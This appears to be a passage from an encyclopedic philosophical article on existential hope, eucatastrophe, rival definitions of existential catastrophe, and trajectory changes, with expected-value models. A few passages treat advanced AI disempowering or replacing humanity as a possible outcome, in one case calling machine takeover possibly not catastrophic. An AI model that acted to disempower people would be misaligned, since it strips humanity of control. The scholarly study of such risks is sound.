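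The fantasy writer J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" in his essay *On Fairy Stories* (given as a lecture in 1939 and published in 1947). It means the sudden joyful turn in a fairy tale, as when the knights in Andrew Lang's *Prince Prigio* come back to life. The prefix is Greek for "good", and "catastrophe" has its old dramatic meaning of a sudden turn. Verlyn Flieger, in a commentary of the same title, notes that the turn has its full effect only if disaster seemed likely beforehand. Similarly, expected value can't jump far if the prospects were already good.

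### Past cases and great filters

Cotton-Barratt and Ord think our world has probably already had at least one existential eucatastrophe, the origin of life. They also count the rise of multicellular life and of intelligence, to the extent that these were not inevitable. This condition matters because the likelier an event was, the less it raises expected value when it happens. Suppose a planet's future is worth nothing unless life gets past a certain step. If the chance of success was 1%, success multiplies the expected value by 100, but if it was 90%, success raises the expected value by only a ninth.

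In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson listed nine steps from a suitable star system to a civilisation that spreads across the universe, with humanity now at the eighth. Space looks dead, so apparently nobody within view has completed the ninth. Hanson inferred that at least one step must be extremely improbable, and called this obstacle the "Great Filter". Cotton-Barratt and Ord count getting past any such filter as an existential eucatastrophe.

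If the improbable steps are behind us, the Earth has had some enormous strokes of luck and our future may be fairly easy. If the early steps were easy, they were not eucatastrophes, and the filter probably lies ahead. Hanson therefore thought evidence of life elsewhere would probably be bad news.

We can't easily tell from the Earth's history which steps were improbable. Hanson illustrates this with someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The three hardest locks would take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. But in the rare cases in which all five locks open within the hour, those three take an average of about 12, 14 and 14 minutes. We can only look back on a history in which every step succeeded, so we can infer almost nothing about how hard a hard step was from the time it took.

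Researchers still disagree about whether there were any hard steps. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the expected time for the main transitions probably exceeds the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead that no step was intrinsically improbable, and that humans appeared late because the Earth's surface took billions of years to become fit for complex life. It doesn't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

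Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, takes an intermediate position, proposing two or three hard steps. His best candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of the complex cells that make up animals, plants and fungi. He doubts that the origin of life was especially unlikely, and he points out that complex multicellular life evolved several times independently, though he allows that animals may be a special case. If he is right, two of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's three examples are doubtful, including the one they were most confident about.

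Greaves adds the industrial revolution to the past candidates. Industry made people far richer, but it also led to nuclear weapons and other technologies that she lists as sources of existential risk. Whether it raised the expected value of the future depends on how these effects balance. Her future candidates are the successful settlement of space, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced artificial intelligence. She also lists advanced AI as a danger, so only the arrival of a version that turns out well could count as a eucatastrophe.

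### Why the idea fits less easily with potential

If humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible, that potential can never rise, so no event could be a eucatastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord add that under Bostrom's definition, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe, because the definition compares us with the most optimistic future we could reach.

If a planet has a one-in-a-million chance of producing life and stays lifeless, it has lost everything compared with its best possible future, but almost nothing compared with what anyone could have expected. The comparison with expectations is more natural, and it leaves room to say that the arrival of life would have been an enormous gain.

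Greaves thinks one could still define a eucatastrophe as a drastic increase in humanity's potential, though she finds this "a bit more awkward". This definition works only if potential can increase, which it can if potential means expected value.

### When raising hope and reducing risk are the same work

Greaves uses a simple model to compare existential hope with existential risk. Let S be a proposition about the future, for example that humanity settles space successfully. The future is worth far more if S is true than if it is false, and far more if S is false than if humanity goes extinct now. As an illustration, let the future be worth 100 if S is true, 10 if S is false, and 0 if humanity goes extinct. If p is the probability of S, the expected value is

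100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 90p.

| Chance of S | Expected value now | Change if S | Change if not S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | +45 (a gain of 82%) | −45 (a loss of 82%) |
| 95% | 95.5 | +4.5 (a gain of about 5%) | −85.5 (a loss of about 90%) |
| 5% | 14.5 | +85.5 (a gain of about 590%) | −4.5 (a loss of 31%) |

At even odds, both changes are large. Greaves counts an event as a eucatastrophe if the gain is at least comparable to the existing expected value of humanity's future, and a gain of 82% is comparable. A loss of 82% is a catastrophe if the threshold is a 50% loss. Making S more likely therefore both raises existential hope and reduces existential risk.

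At 95%, S is close to what everyone already expects, so only its failure would be a large change. People who work to make S more likely are then only reducing existential risk. At 5%, everyone expects failure, so they are raising existential hope instead. Failure would still lower expected value by 31%, because even a 5% chance of a future worth 100 contributes about a third of the total. If the chance were 1%, failure would lower expected value by only about 8%.

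In all three cases, raising the probability of S by one percentage point adds 0.9 points of expected value, so doing so is worth the same whether we call it hope or risk reduction.

The overlap also depends on where we set the thresholds. In this example not-S leaves a future worth 10, so it never removes more than 90% of the expected value and is never a catastrophe at a 90% threshold. Greaves also mentions a stricter standard for eucatastrophes, which she credits to Ord, under which the gain must be "many times" the existing value. At even odds S can't meet that standard, because it can at most double the expected value unless not-S would be worse than extinction.

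Greaves says it isn't clear which standard is more useful. They reflect different ideas of the opposite of a catastrophe. A gain equal to the existing expected value adds as much as immediate extinction would remove, but an event that undoes a 90% loss has to multiply what is left by ten, a gain of 900%. The stricter standard is better suited to recoveries such as the escape from Dictatorship, and the looser one to comparing gains and losses from the same starting point.

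### Events, non-events and preparation

In the model, not-S is only the absence of S and needn't happen at any particular time. Greaves thinks it natural, though not compulsory, to define an event more strictly. Under a stricter definition, founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, but never founding one isn't, because there is no day on which it happens. Someone could therefore call space settlement a eucatastrophe without calling the failure to settle space a catastrophe. An event that made settlement much less likely, such as a permanent global ban, could still be a catastrophe.

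This helps with Plateau. If people go on living well without inventing much, they may have missed a eucatastrophe, but it is hard to say when a catastrophe struck them. If a world government makes further invention impossible, there is at least an event that could count as the catastrophe. But a slow decline in the chance of S would matter as much as a sudden one of the same size, even if no one could date the loss.

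Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that some people are already working to reduce existential risk by finding and averting specific threats, while others are working to raise existential hope by making the world ready for "whatever obstacles come". Greaves finds the connection between such preparation and existential hope "obscure". If the obstacles are further dangers, preparing for them is just a general way of reducing existential risk.

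Ord's idea of existential security suggests that preparation can raise existential hope, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord say, but also that Greaves is right not to count it as a separate strategy from reducing risk. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth one unit, up to a limit of a million centuries. On Ord's figures, an unexpected switch from a constant risk of 1% per century to a steadily falling one would raise the expected value from about 100 units to about 900,000. That would be a eucatastrophe by any standard, and it would consist entirely of reducing risk.

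### Whether anyone can bring one about

Greaves leaves open how valuable it is to try to raise existential hope. For her, this depends on whether any eucatastrophe is at all plausible, how much people can do to make one more likely, and what resources that would take. The past examples fit Tolkien's description of the turn in a fairy tale as a grace "never to be counted on to recur", but they are weak evidence about what deliberate effort could achieve. Nobody planned the origin of life, and the people who built the first steam engines weren't trying to improve the long-term future of humanity.

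A eucatastrophe brought about by a successful plan would also be less dramatic than the word suggests. Suppose a research programme raised the chance of S from 5% to 95%. The expected value would rise from 14.5 to 95.5, a gain of about 560%, and S actually happening would then add less than 5%. The eucatastrophe would be the success of the research, perhaps decades before anybody enjoyed the results.

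### How organisations use the term now

Organisations that talk about existential hope today mostly mean something looser. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, runs a programme called Existential Hope. Existential Hope's *What if the future could actually be good?*, which introduces the programme's newsletter, uses the term for the belief that we can build a future in which humanity "doesn't just survive, but flourishes". The programme has a podcast that invites experts to describe a positive future. The programme also supports seven early-career scientists and entrepreneurs each year, according to Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope*. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with powerful technologies, has backed the programme's expansion. Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026), a July notice, lists a recommended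 grant of $485,000 for creating "compelling, actionable visions" to guide technology.

The philosopher SJ Beard uses the term differently. In an announcement of a talk by Beard, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge describes existential hope as the possibility that humanity can shape its own future so as to avoid annihilation. In the model's terms, this is closer to reducing existential risk than to seeking a great leap upwards. Beard (2025), in *Existential Hope*, argues that people need to overcome their sense of individual powerlessness and work together. Stephen Cherry (2025), in *Book review*, stresses that this hope grows out of courage, curiosity and compassion, and isn't optimism.

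According to the summary of a Foresight Institute interview, *Can You Build a Great Future by Just Being a Good Person?*, Beard also argues that aiming for a "happy ever after" might be dangerous, and that improving the world one generation at a time is less likely to backfire. This is a reasonable worry about any attempt to bring about a eucatastrophe, especially one that requires everyone to accept one group's idea of a good future.

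These uses are legitimate but easy to confuse with the technical one. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, existential hope is a probability, and people becoming more hopeful doesn't raise it. It can be low even when the future looks good. If S already has a 95% chance, a good future is almost certain, but S happening would raise expected value too little to count as a eucatastrophe, so it adds nothing to existential hope. Someone who says that there is a lot of existential hope may mean that the future looks good, or that it looks mediocre but has a real chance of becoming far better.

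## The view that the definition should avoid contested values

Definitions based on lost potential or lost expected value require someone to judge how good different futures would be, and people who judge differently will disagree about which events are catastrophes. Some critics would prefer terms that a utilitarian, a Catholic and a radical environmentalist could apply to the same event with the same result. The three would need to agree about what has happened, but could still disagree about how the future should go.

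The main argument for this view is that forecasters should be able to check each other's work, so a second team with the same evidence should be able to repeat a risk assessment and reach a similar answer. Cremer and Kemp think the usual definitions are too ambiguous for that, because they don't settle how severe a loss must be, how likely it must be to last, or how probable an event must be to count as a risk. A loss threshold of 90% settles the severity, but the second team would still have to put a value on humanity's whole future, and it might reach the first team's answer only if it shared the first team's ethics. Defining the risk as extinction would avoid this problem, since teams with opposite moral views can still agree on whether anyone is alive.

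Another argument is political, since a government serves people with many ideas of a good life and can't easily plan around just one. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to say clearly which risks look threatening on a wide range of values, and which do so only on a particular view of our potential. For example, someone who hopes technology will free us from our biological limits will see slower progress as a danger, while someone else may see faster progress as the danger.

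Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who define existential risk by value, both suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages. One possible advantage is that scientists in settings that discourage openly evaluative language might discuss the subject more readily.

### Separating ethics from forecasting

Cremer and Kemp would divide the subject into four fields. Extinction ethics would cover how good or bad human extinction would be on different moral views. Existential ethics would cover how good or bad different forms of society would be on those views, and would include arguments about humanity's potential. The study of catastrophic risk would cover the causes of global catastrophes, and the study of extinction risk the causes of human extinction, which may include earlier catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp consider the two kinds of ethics mainly philosophical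 and the two kinds of risk suited to scientific analysis.

An epidemiologist could then estimate the chance that a pandemic kills everybody without first deciding whether it matters that later generations would never be born. But Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective, and that we need some existential ethics to judge whether a protective measure is proportionate. As a first step in existential ethics, they suggest listing dystopias that most theories of value would reject, which should be easier than agreeing on what our potential is.

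American law already takes roughly this approach. The U.S. Code defines "existential risk" as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It separately defines "global catastrophic risk" as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization" around the world. A 2022 act requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess such risks and report to Congress every ten years. The department published its first assessment in the autumn of 2024, according to Pielke (2024) in *Global Existential Risks*.

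The extinction clause is very clear, but the other clause is less neutral than it looks. "Setting back" a civilisation means moving it away from where it ought to be heading, so someone who thinks industrial society was a mistake would not call a return to farming a setback. The same section of the law also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats" as anything that might destroy critical infrastructure or significantly harm civilisation. That definition doesn't mention extinction.

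### Extinction

The simplest candidate is the extinction of the human species, but Greaves argues that this needs refining. The concern must be early extinction, and successors who think and feel as richly as we do could take our place. Replacing "the human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth" is still not right, because our descendants might leave an uninhabitable Earth and live equally well elsewhere. The survival of an unrelated alien civilisation also should not make up for our loss. Greaves therefore arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

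She classes this definition as purely descriptive, but two of its words are hard to use without some view of what matters. We call a death at 30 premature because we know roughly how long people live, but we have no such standard for humanity. "Premature" could mean earlier than physics requires, in which case an extinction after a trillion good years could count, or it could mean earlier than would be best, which is a value judgment. An assessor can avoid the problem by counting only extinctions before a set date, such as 2200, but then someone has to explain why that date matters.

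Whether a being is sentient, meaning whether it feels anything, is a factual question, but Greaves includes "sentient" in the definition because she thinks the capacity for wellbeing is part of what makes our survival important. She allows, in a note, that a takeover by machines without feelings need not be a catastrophe if those machines went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. The word also makes the definition harder to apply. If machines replaced us, two observers could agree about everything the machines did and still disagree about whether the machines were conscious, and so about whether extinction had occurred.

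Many people would reject Greaves's wording because they care about human beings in particular. Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that most people take human extinction to mean the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, while many futurists count any successors as part of humanity. Two people can therefore both say they oppose human extinction even though one would resist our replacement by machines and the other would welcome it.

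Finneron-Burns argues in *'Humanity'* that what we count as humanity's extinction depends on what we value about human beings. She proposes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On this account, humanity would be extinct if computer copies of our minds replaced us, even if the copies could do everything we can. It would also be extinct if a virus permanently destroyed everyone's ability to reason, or if everyone lived a wretched life under a totalitarian world government, even if billions of people were still alive. That is a strange use of the word, but it shows that "extinction" is a descriptive term only once people have agreed on what has to survive.

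Cremer and Kemp propose studying *Homo sapiens*, partly because researchers can ask existing people what future they want. Any biologist could check whether the last member of the species has died, and no other candidate is as easy to replicate.

Even people who agree on that definition may disagree about why the event would be bad. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Suppose a pandemic kills everyone. One person thinks this is bad only because of the suffering and the roughly 8 billion lives cut short, so for her the badness stops growing after the last death. Another person also counts everyone who will now never exist, so for him the badness rises sharply when the last survivor dies. Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could live on Earth over the next 10 million years, about 60,000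 times the present population.

This affects what each of them would do about a one-in-ten-thousand chance of such a pandemic, even though they agree about the definition and the probability. If they simply count lives, the first person expects 800,000 lives to be lost. The second expects about 50 billion to be lost, so he would rather prevent this pandemic than one that was certain to kill half the people now alive but would leave the long-term future intact.

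An extinction-only definition leaves out Plateau, the billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology, and Cremer and Kemp would count that in its favour. It also leaves out Dictatorship, the global tyranny with a 1% chance of ever ending, which is a serious problem if the definition is used to choose policies. Cremer and Kemp discuss Bostrom's argument for extreme surveillance and policing to protect against existential threats, and they note that an authoritarian state might take over such a system. If the system cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 4% but raised the chance of Dictatorship from 1% to 6%, an analyst who tracked only extinction would report an improvement.

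Cremer and Kemp would want people to catch this through existential ethics and public deliberation. That division of labour is sensible, but it means no one should decide the matter on the extinction figure alone.

### Capacities that humanity never regains

A wider definition would also count the permanent loss of important capacities, such as the ability to rebuild a complex society after a disaster. This seems to keep much of the clarity of the extinction definition, because researchers can investigate whether survivors could restart agriculture or industry without deciding whether an industrial society is good.

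*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) takes this approach, listing three outcomes to which advanced AI might contribute. The first is extinction, in which no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. The second is irreversible collapse, in which people may survive but permanently lose the capacity for "a viable human civilizational future". The third is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic way to regain it, perhaps while living in comfort.

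Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence about each outcome, since proof that AI could cause enormous damage isn't proof that it could kill everyone or prevent recovery. They also warn against multiplying the probabilities together. If humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding each of the three outcomes after some disaster, its chance of avoiding all of them could be anywhere from 70%, if no two ever occur together, to 90%, if all three always do. Publishing the three figures separately, along with any overlap, lets readers who care about different outcomes use the same forecast.

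The difficulty is choosing the capacities. Most people would be relieved if humanity permanently lost the ability to build nuclear weapons, so we need to say which capacities matter, and the usual candidates are open to dispute. Cremer and Kemp, for instance, doubt that everyone who values virtue, freedom or equality would see a permanent loss of industry as a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki leave it to the assessor to specify the functions of concern and what would count as restoring them. They also call a collapse existential only if it destroys or drastically curtails humanity's "long-term potential", so whether a collapse counts as existential still depends on Bostrom's evaluative term.

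Sienicki and Sienicki separate how long a collapse lasts from whether people can recover from it, since a society might stay poor for centuries and then rebuild. They add that neither a failure to recover by some date nor a low estimated chance of recovery proves that recovery is impossible. An assessor who wanted a usable test could, for example, count a collapse as unrecoverable if survivors have less than a 5% chance of restoring writing, agriculture and electric power within 10,000 years. Other teams could apply that test, but they might reasonably ask why electric power is on the list, and the 5% cut-off would be as arbitrary here as it was for potential.

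The definition comes close to including Dictatorship as a form of disempowerment, but two questions remain. One is whether a 1% chance of escape is "realistic". The other is who has lost influence, because the dictators are human beings too and have plenty of it. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that classifying disempowerment as existential involves judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests they represent. To include Dictatorship, we have to judge that control by a few rulers is no substitute for influence by everyone else.

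Almost everyone outside the regime would make that judgement. This suggests that a shared definition can rely on values, as long as few people dispute them. Cremer and Kemp's proposed list of widely rejected dystopias would meet that condition, though it would exclude any future that people disagree about.

Plateau isn't a catastrophe on this definition either, because its people have lost nothing. But suppose a war destroyed modern industry after the easily mined fuels had run out, and the survivors' descendants then lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years. This would probably count as an irreversible collapse, even though life from then on would be just like life in Plateau. The definition measures losses from humanity's present position, which are easier to establish than what humanity might have gained. It therefore treats our present level of technology as important, with no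 stated reason.

### Keeping options open

People who disagree about which future is best may still agree to keep their options open. An existential catastrophe would then be an event that permanently closes off most of the futures humanity could have chosen. Ord's Long Reflection relies on a similar idea, and the philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) generalizes it.

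MacAskill defines viatopia as a stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what such a future would be like. The name means "by way of this place". He compares us to travellers lost in the wilderness who don't know where they should end up, but know they should climb to higher ground and look around. He argues that societies that aimed directly at a utopia have a bad record because each generation's idea of perfection has looked appalling to later ones. He also thinks that solving the most urgent problems one at a time won't be enough when AI far more capable than any human arrives and many huge problems need attention at once.

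MacAskill borrows an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls to describe viatopia without describing the final destination. Rawls identified "primary goods" that rational people want whatever else they want. The equivalent for a society would be things that help it whatever future its people are aiming at. MacAskill's provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, technological capability, an ability to avoid war, and very low levels of catastrophic risk. Most of these are hard to object to, but the people of Plateau might well object to technological capability if they believe it would make their way of life harder to preserve.

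Viatopia is a goal and doesn't define existential catastrophe. MacAskill's *Better Futures* presents work on improving the future as complementary to avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction. Still, the idea suggests defining existential catastrophe as anything that permanently prevents humanity from reaching viatopia.

The main objection is that only some options are worth protecting. A permanent end to slavery closes off every future in which slavery returns, and nobody should regret that. Cremer and Kemp raise this point against Ord, saying that he presumably wants to preserve only morally valuable options, in which case we must know which futures are dystopian before the Long Reflection begins. Forethought seems to accept this, since its list of favourable conditions includes both keeping a wide variety of futures possible and steering away from dystopias. The list also includes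 enough stability that nobody can easily overturn viatopia once it exists, which would itself close off some futures.

Counting options without judging them is not a promising alternative. If every possible arrangement of matter counts as an option, a galaxy of empty rock has an enormous number of them. Counting only the arrangements that people might choose is still not enough, because in Dictatorship, rulers with advanced technology and total control could turn the world into almost anything, including a free society. Their subjects have lost their options, but as with disempowerment, Dictatorship meets the definition only after we decide whose choices count.

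Option value distinguishes between versions of Plateau better than the other candidates do. If people could return to inventing things whenever they liked, they have kept their options and no catastrophe has occurred, but if a world government made invention permanently impossible, they have lost most of their options. This matches the difference between neglecting one's potential and losing it. However, life might be identical in the two cases for a billion years, and a contented farmer under the ban could fairly ask what harm it does to lose an option that nobody wants.

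### Where the disagreement goes

Greaves has a more general reason to doubt that descriptive definitions help people with different values talk to each other, which is that the choice of definition only changes what they disagree about. With a descriptive definition, they can agree about which events qualify but will disagree about how bad those events are, whereas with an evaluative one, they can agree that anything that qualifies is terrible but will disagree about what qualifies. Greaves doesn't think either disagreement is clearly better to have.

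The descriptive arrangement is probably better for published forecasts. A reader who sees an estimate for extinction can apply her own view of how bad that would be, whereas a single figure for existential catastrophe may include outcomes, such as Plateau, that she wouldn't mind. The arrangement doesn't have this advantage for setting priorities. Torres's two people agree about the chance of the pandemic but would still divide a health budget very differently, and a government can't decide which of them to follow by defining "extinction".

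A descriptive definition can also hide the values that went into it. Greaves explains that we usually get one by starting with an evaluative idea and replacing it with a description that we think picks out the important real cases. This relies on our beliefs about what is bad and what is likely to happen, so the description may miss the cases that matter most to someone with different beliefs. An environmentalist might ask why a list of catastrophes includes the end of human industry but not the loss of most other species. Cremer and Kemp complain that abstract talk of "potential" can mask a researcher's values, but a list of plain facts can do the same unless the researcher explains how she chose them.

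For scientific work, Greaves suggests keeping the definition evaluative and using it to pick out events that deserve separate, less value-laden study, such as AI helping a regime to make itself permanent. In practice this is close to what Cremer and Kemp want, since both proposals would let a scientist estimate the chance of a specific event without first settling what makes a future good. However, Greaves would let a theory of value guide the choice of events, while Cremer and Kemp would begin with extinction and global catastrophe and let public deliberation decide which other futures people most want to avoid.

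## The view that long-run harms form a continuum

If the threshold is a 50% loss of the expected value of humanity's future, an event that removes 51% is an existential catastrophe and one that removes 49% is not, although they are almost equally bad. Descriptive definitions have a similar problem, since a society that keeps just enough industry not to count as collapsed may be hardly better off than one that doesn't. Some philosophers therefore think that how much an event changes the expected value of the future matters more than whether it counts as an existential catastrophe. On this view, long-run harms form a continuum, with extinction at one end and slightly unjust laws that last a million years somewhere along it.

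### Trajectory changes

In the philosophy doctoral thesis *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) argues that the usual case for reducing existential risk also supports making other lasting improvements to the future. The usual case is that the future could be enormously good, and a 1% risk of losing it removes 1% of its expected value. By the same reasoning, anything else that made the whole future 1% better would be worth about as much as eliminating that risk. Beckstead's example is teaching the next generation slightly better moral values, which might permanently improve social norms and political systems.

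He pictures the world's "development trajectory" as a set of graphs showing how important things, such as wealth or happiness, change over time. Some good acts bring quick and fairly predictable benefits, as when a doctor cures a child's blindness. Others speed the world along its trajectory. Thomas Edison's light bulb mostly did this, because somebody else would have invented one later. A trajectory change alters the course itself. The US Constitution is an example, because its framers could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote is hard to amend. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme trajectory change, though some later work, such as *Past and future trajectory changes*, reserves the term for other ways of improving the long-term future.

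Beckstead gives humanity at least a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. Its expected lifespan is therefore at least 10 billion years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years of civilisation. A change in social norms that made the whole future a millionth better would be worth the same. Preventing extinction would be a far greater achievement than improving a norm, but Beckstead thinks improving a norm may be much easier.

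It may also be much harder to plan. Nobody could have predicted the long-run effects of Jesus's life, and even people who knew the Constitution would matter would have struggled to say what to put in it. Beckstead therefore suspects that the best methods are often indirect, such as improving education, science and government.

Beckstead was objecting to Bostrom, who had argued in 2003 that total utilitarians should make minimising existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Bostrom had introduced Maxipok in 2002 as a rule of thumb for moral action, and he restated it in 2013 for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity. Beckstead also set out his objection in a shorter post, listed in the EA Forum's *Trajectory change* as *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (May 2013).

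Bostrom replied that weakening a principle can always make it more likely to be correct, but that it stops being helpful once it amounts only to doing what is best. He added that his concept already covers the largest trajectory changes, since getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state is an existential catastrophe. In a passage quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, he says that the concept is most useful if likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and less useful if there is a wide range of likely futures in between. Bostrom leaned towards the first view, but he accepted that some things, such as the world's values and its ability to coordinate, might vary by degrees and affect the long-term outcome by degrees. He and Beckstead therefore disagreed more about which futures are likely than about ethics.

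### Comparing changes to the whole future

Ord's 2023 chapter *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* makes the comparison exact. He plots the value humanity is achieving at each moment against time, as a single curve. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, which equals the average value per year, *v*, times the number of years humanity lasts, *T*. This assumes that we can assign value to particular times and add it up, so it doesn't fit every axiology. For instance, it excludes a theory that ranks futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live.

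Ord then asks what various small, permanent changes to the curve would be worth.

| Change | Effect | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Humanity reaches every later stage *d* years sooner | (final value per year − present value per year) × *d* |
| Gain | Every year is better by a fixed amount *g* | *g* × *T* |
| Enhancement | Every year is better by a fraction *f* | *f* × *v* × *T* |
| Reduction of near-term existential risk | The chance of survival rises by a fraction *f* | *f* × *v* × *T* |

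The last two rows have the same formula. If a project raises humanity's chance of surviving the near future from 80% to 81%, that is a relative increase of 1/80, or 1.25%. A reform that made every future year 1.25% better would be worth the same.

Advancements do worse because their value doesn't grow with the length of the future. Suppose humanity will last a million years and spend most of them at a high plateau. Bringing all progress forward by one year is then worth roughly as much as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million, and Ord thinks raising the chance of survival by that much is far easier. The figure in the table also assumes that humanity's end date stays fixed. If progress brings the end forward too, perhaps because a dangerous technology arrives sooner, the advancement's only effect is to remove a year at today's level.

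Ord nevertheless thinks reducing existential risk has a practical advantage, because many apparent enhancements would have happened anyway. If campaigners abolish an unjust law that would otherwise have lasted another fifty years, they have improved fifty years rather than a million. Preventing extinction avoids this problem, since nobody could have reversed the extinction later. For an enhancement to matter as much, something must stop later generations from making the same improvement. Ord's example is a date at which humanity's guiding values become fixed, so improvements made before then last and later ones are impossible.

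### Maxipok and two kinds of impact

MacAskill and Assadi use *Beyond Existential Risk* to argue against Maxipok directly. As noted earlier, they separate the benefit of making a catastrophe less likely from the benefit of making the future better if none happens. Let *x* be the action and *b* a baseline in which someone simply wastes the time or money they could have used. *C* is an existential catastrophe, and *V* is the value of the future. P<sub>x</sub> is the probability of avoiding *C* if the person does *x*, and K<sub>x</sub> is the expected value of *V* if they do *x* and *C* doesn't happen. P<sub>b</sub> and K<sub>b</sub> are the same quantities for the baseline. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth 0, the increase in expected value from doing *x* is

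ΔEV<sub>x</sub> = (P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>).

They call the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. Maxipok tells us to consider only existential impact.

In their example, Strong World Government, advanced biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth, and the world's governments are deciding whether to unite. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% worse at all future times.

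Let the future be worth 100 if humanity survives without the new government, and ignore all other risks. Then P<sub>b</sub> is 0.99, K<sub>b</sub> is 100, P<sub>x</sub> is 1 and K<sub>x</sub> is 95, so

ΔEV<sub>x</sub> = (1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4.

The expected value of the future falls from 99 to 95. The government is still the better option under Maxipok, because it makes survival certain and a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. With a loss threshold of 50%, this would be true even if the government made the future 40% worse.

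The result depends on the harm being moderate and certain. Suppose instead that the government had a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny with a value of zero, and otherwise did no harm. The expected value would again be 95, but the whole 4-point loss would now be existential impact, so Maxipok would rule out the plan. Anyone who cares about expected value seems to have little reason to treat the two governments so differently.

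MacAskill and Assadi test a more careful version of Maxipok, which covers only the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future rather than every choice. In this version, any action close to the best overall is also close to the best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might need to have at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. If that were true, people could ignore trajectory impact and lose very little.

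### Whether futures fall into two clusters

Long-run harms would not form a continuum if futures were sufficiently all or nothing. MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the claim that, whatever we do, the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or close to some very high value. Suppose that every possible future is worth either less than 0.1 or more than 99.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. No action could then make a good future more than 0.1 points better or worse while leaving it good, whereas removing a 1% risk of extinction would add about 1 point of expected value. The Strong World Government case could not arise, because no future would be worth 95.

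MacAskill and Assadi consider three arguments for Dichotomy. Two are that value has a low upper limit and that the best uses of resources are vastly better than nearly all others. The third is Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible track over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity, which pulls in any object that comes close enough to a planet. For example, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might be bound to reach 90% eventually. In that case, the world government's authoritarian habits would wear off, and its only lasting effect would be to prevent extinction.

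*Beyond Maxipok*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong, offers a reason to expect something like this. A great future requires many correct decisions, and people are very unlikely to get nearly all of them right by luck. So most great futures are ones where humanity has a reliable way of making decisions, and a process that reliable will probably get almost everything right. Fine but unremarkable futures are also possible on this view, but they are worth so little compared with great ones that they hardly affect the total.

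There is also an economic argument for convergence. People get less and less from each extra pound they spend on themselves, but the good each extra pound does for others need not diminish. Suppose a person's satisfaction is ln *x* + *y*/1,000,000, where *x* is the number of pounds they spend on themselves and *y* the number they spend on doing good. They would get more satisfaction from spending each pound on themselves until they had spent a million that way, and more from doing good after that. With half a million pounds they would give nothing away, but with a billion they would give away 99.9%. If future people are rich enough, they might spend almost all their money on doing good, even if their wish to do so is weak.

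MacAskill and Assadi reply that people could have equally insatiable desires for other things. Someone might collect star systems as a hobby, or build endless temples to a favoured god. Many people might each want to be the richest person alive, and no amount of wealth could satisfy them all. The argument therefore gives us some reason to expect very rich people to pursue large projects, but much less reason to expect those projects to be good.

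An immortal dictator is an even harder case for convergence. She might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or she might avoid moral arguments because she suspects they would change her mind. Cultural competition wouldn't force her to change, since she would have no competitors. Her society could be anywhere from wonderful to terrible, depending mainly on what she wanted. *Beyond Maxipok* allows for this too, since a thoughtful dictatorship could reflect for a very long time and still miss what matters.

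Even if some groups converge on the best way of living, others may not, and the groups may divide space between them. Suppose one group makes excellent use of 60% of the available resources and the others produce almost nothing of value. The future is then worth about 60 points on a scale where the best possible future is worth 100. Raising the first group's share to 61% would add 1 point. Removing a 1% risk of extinction would add only 0.6 points, because the future at stake is worth 60.

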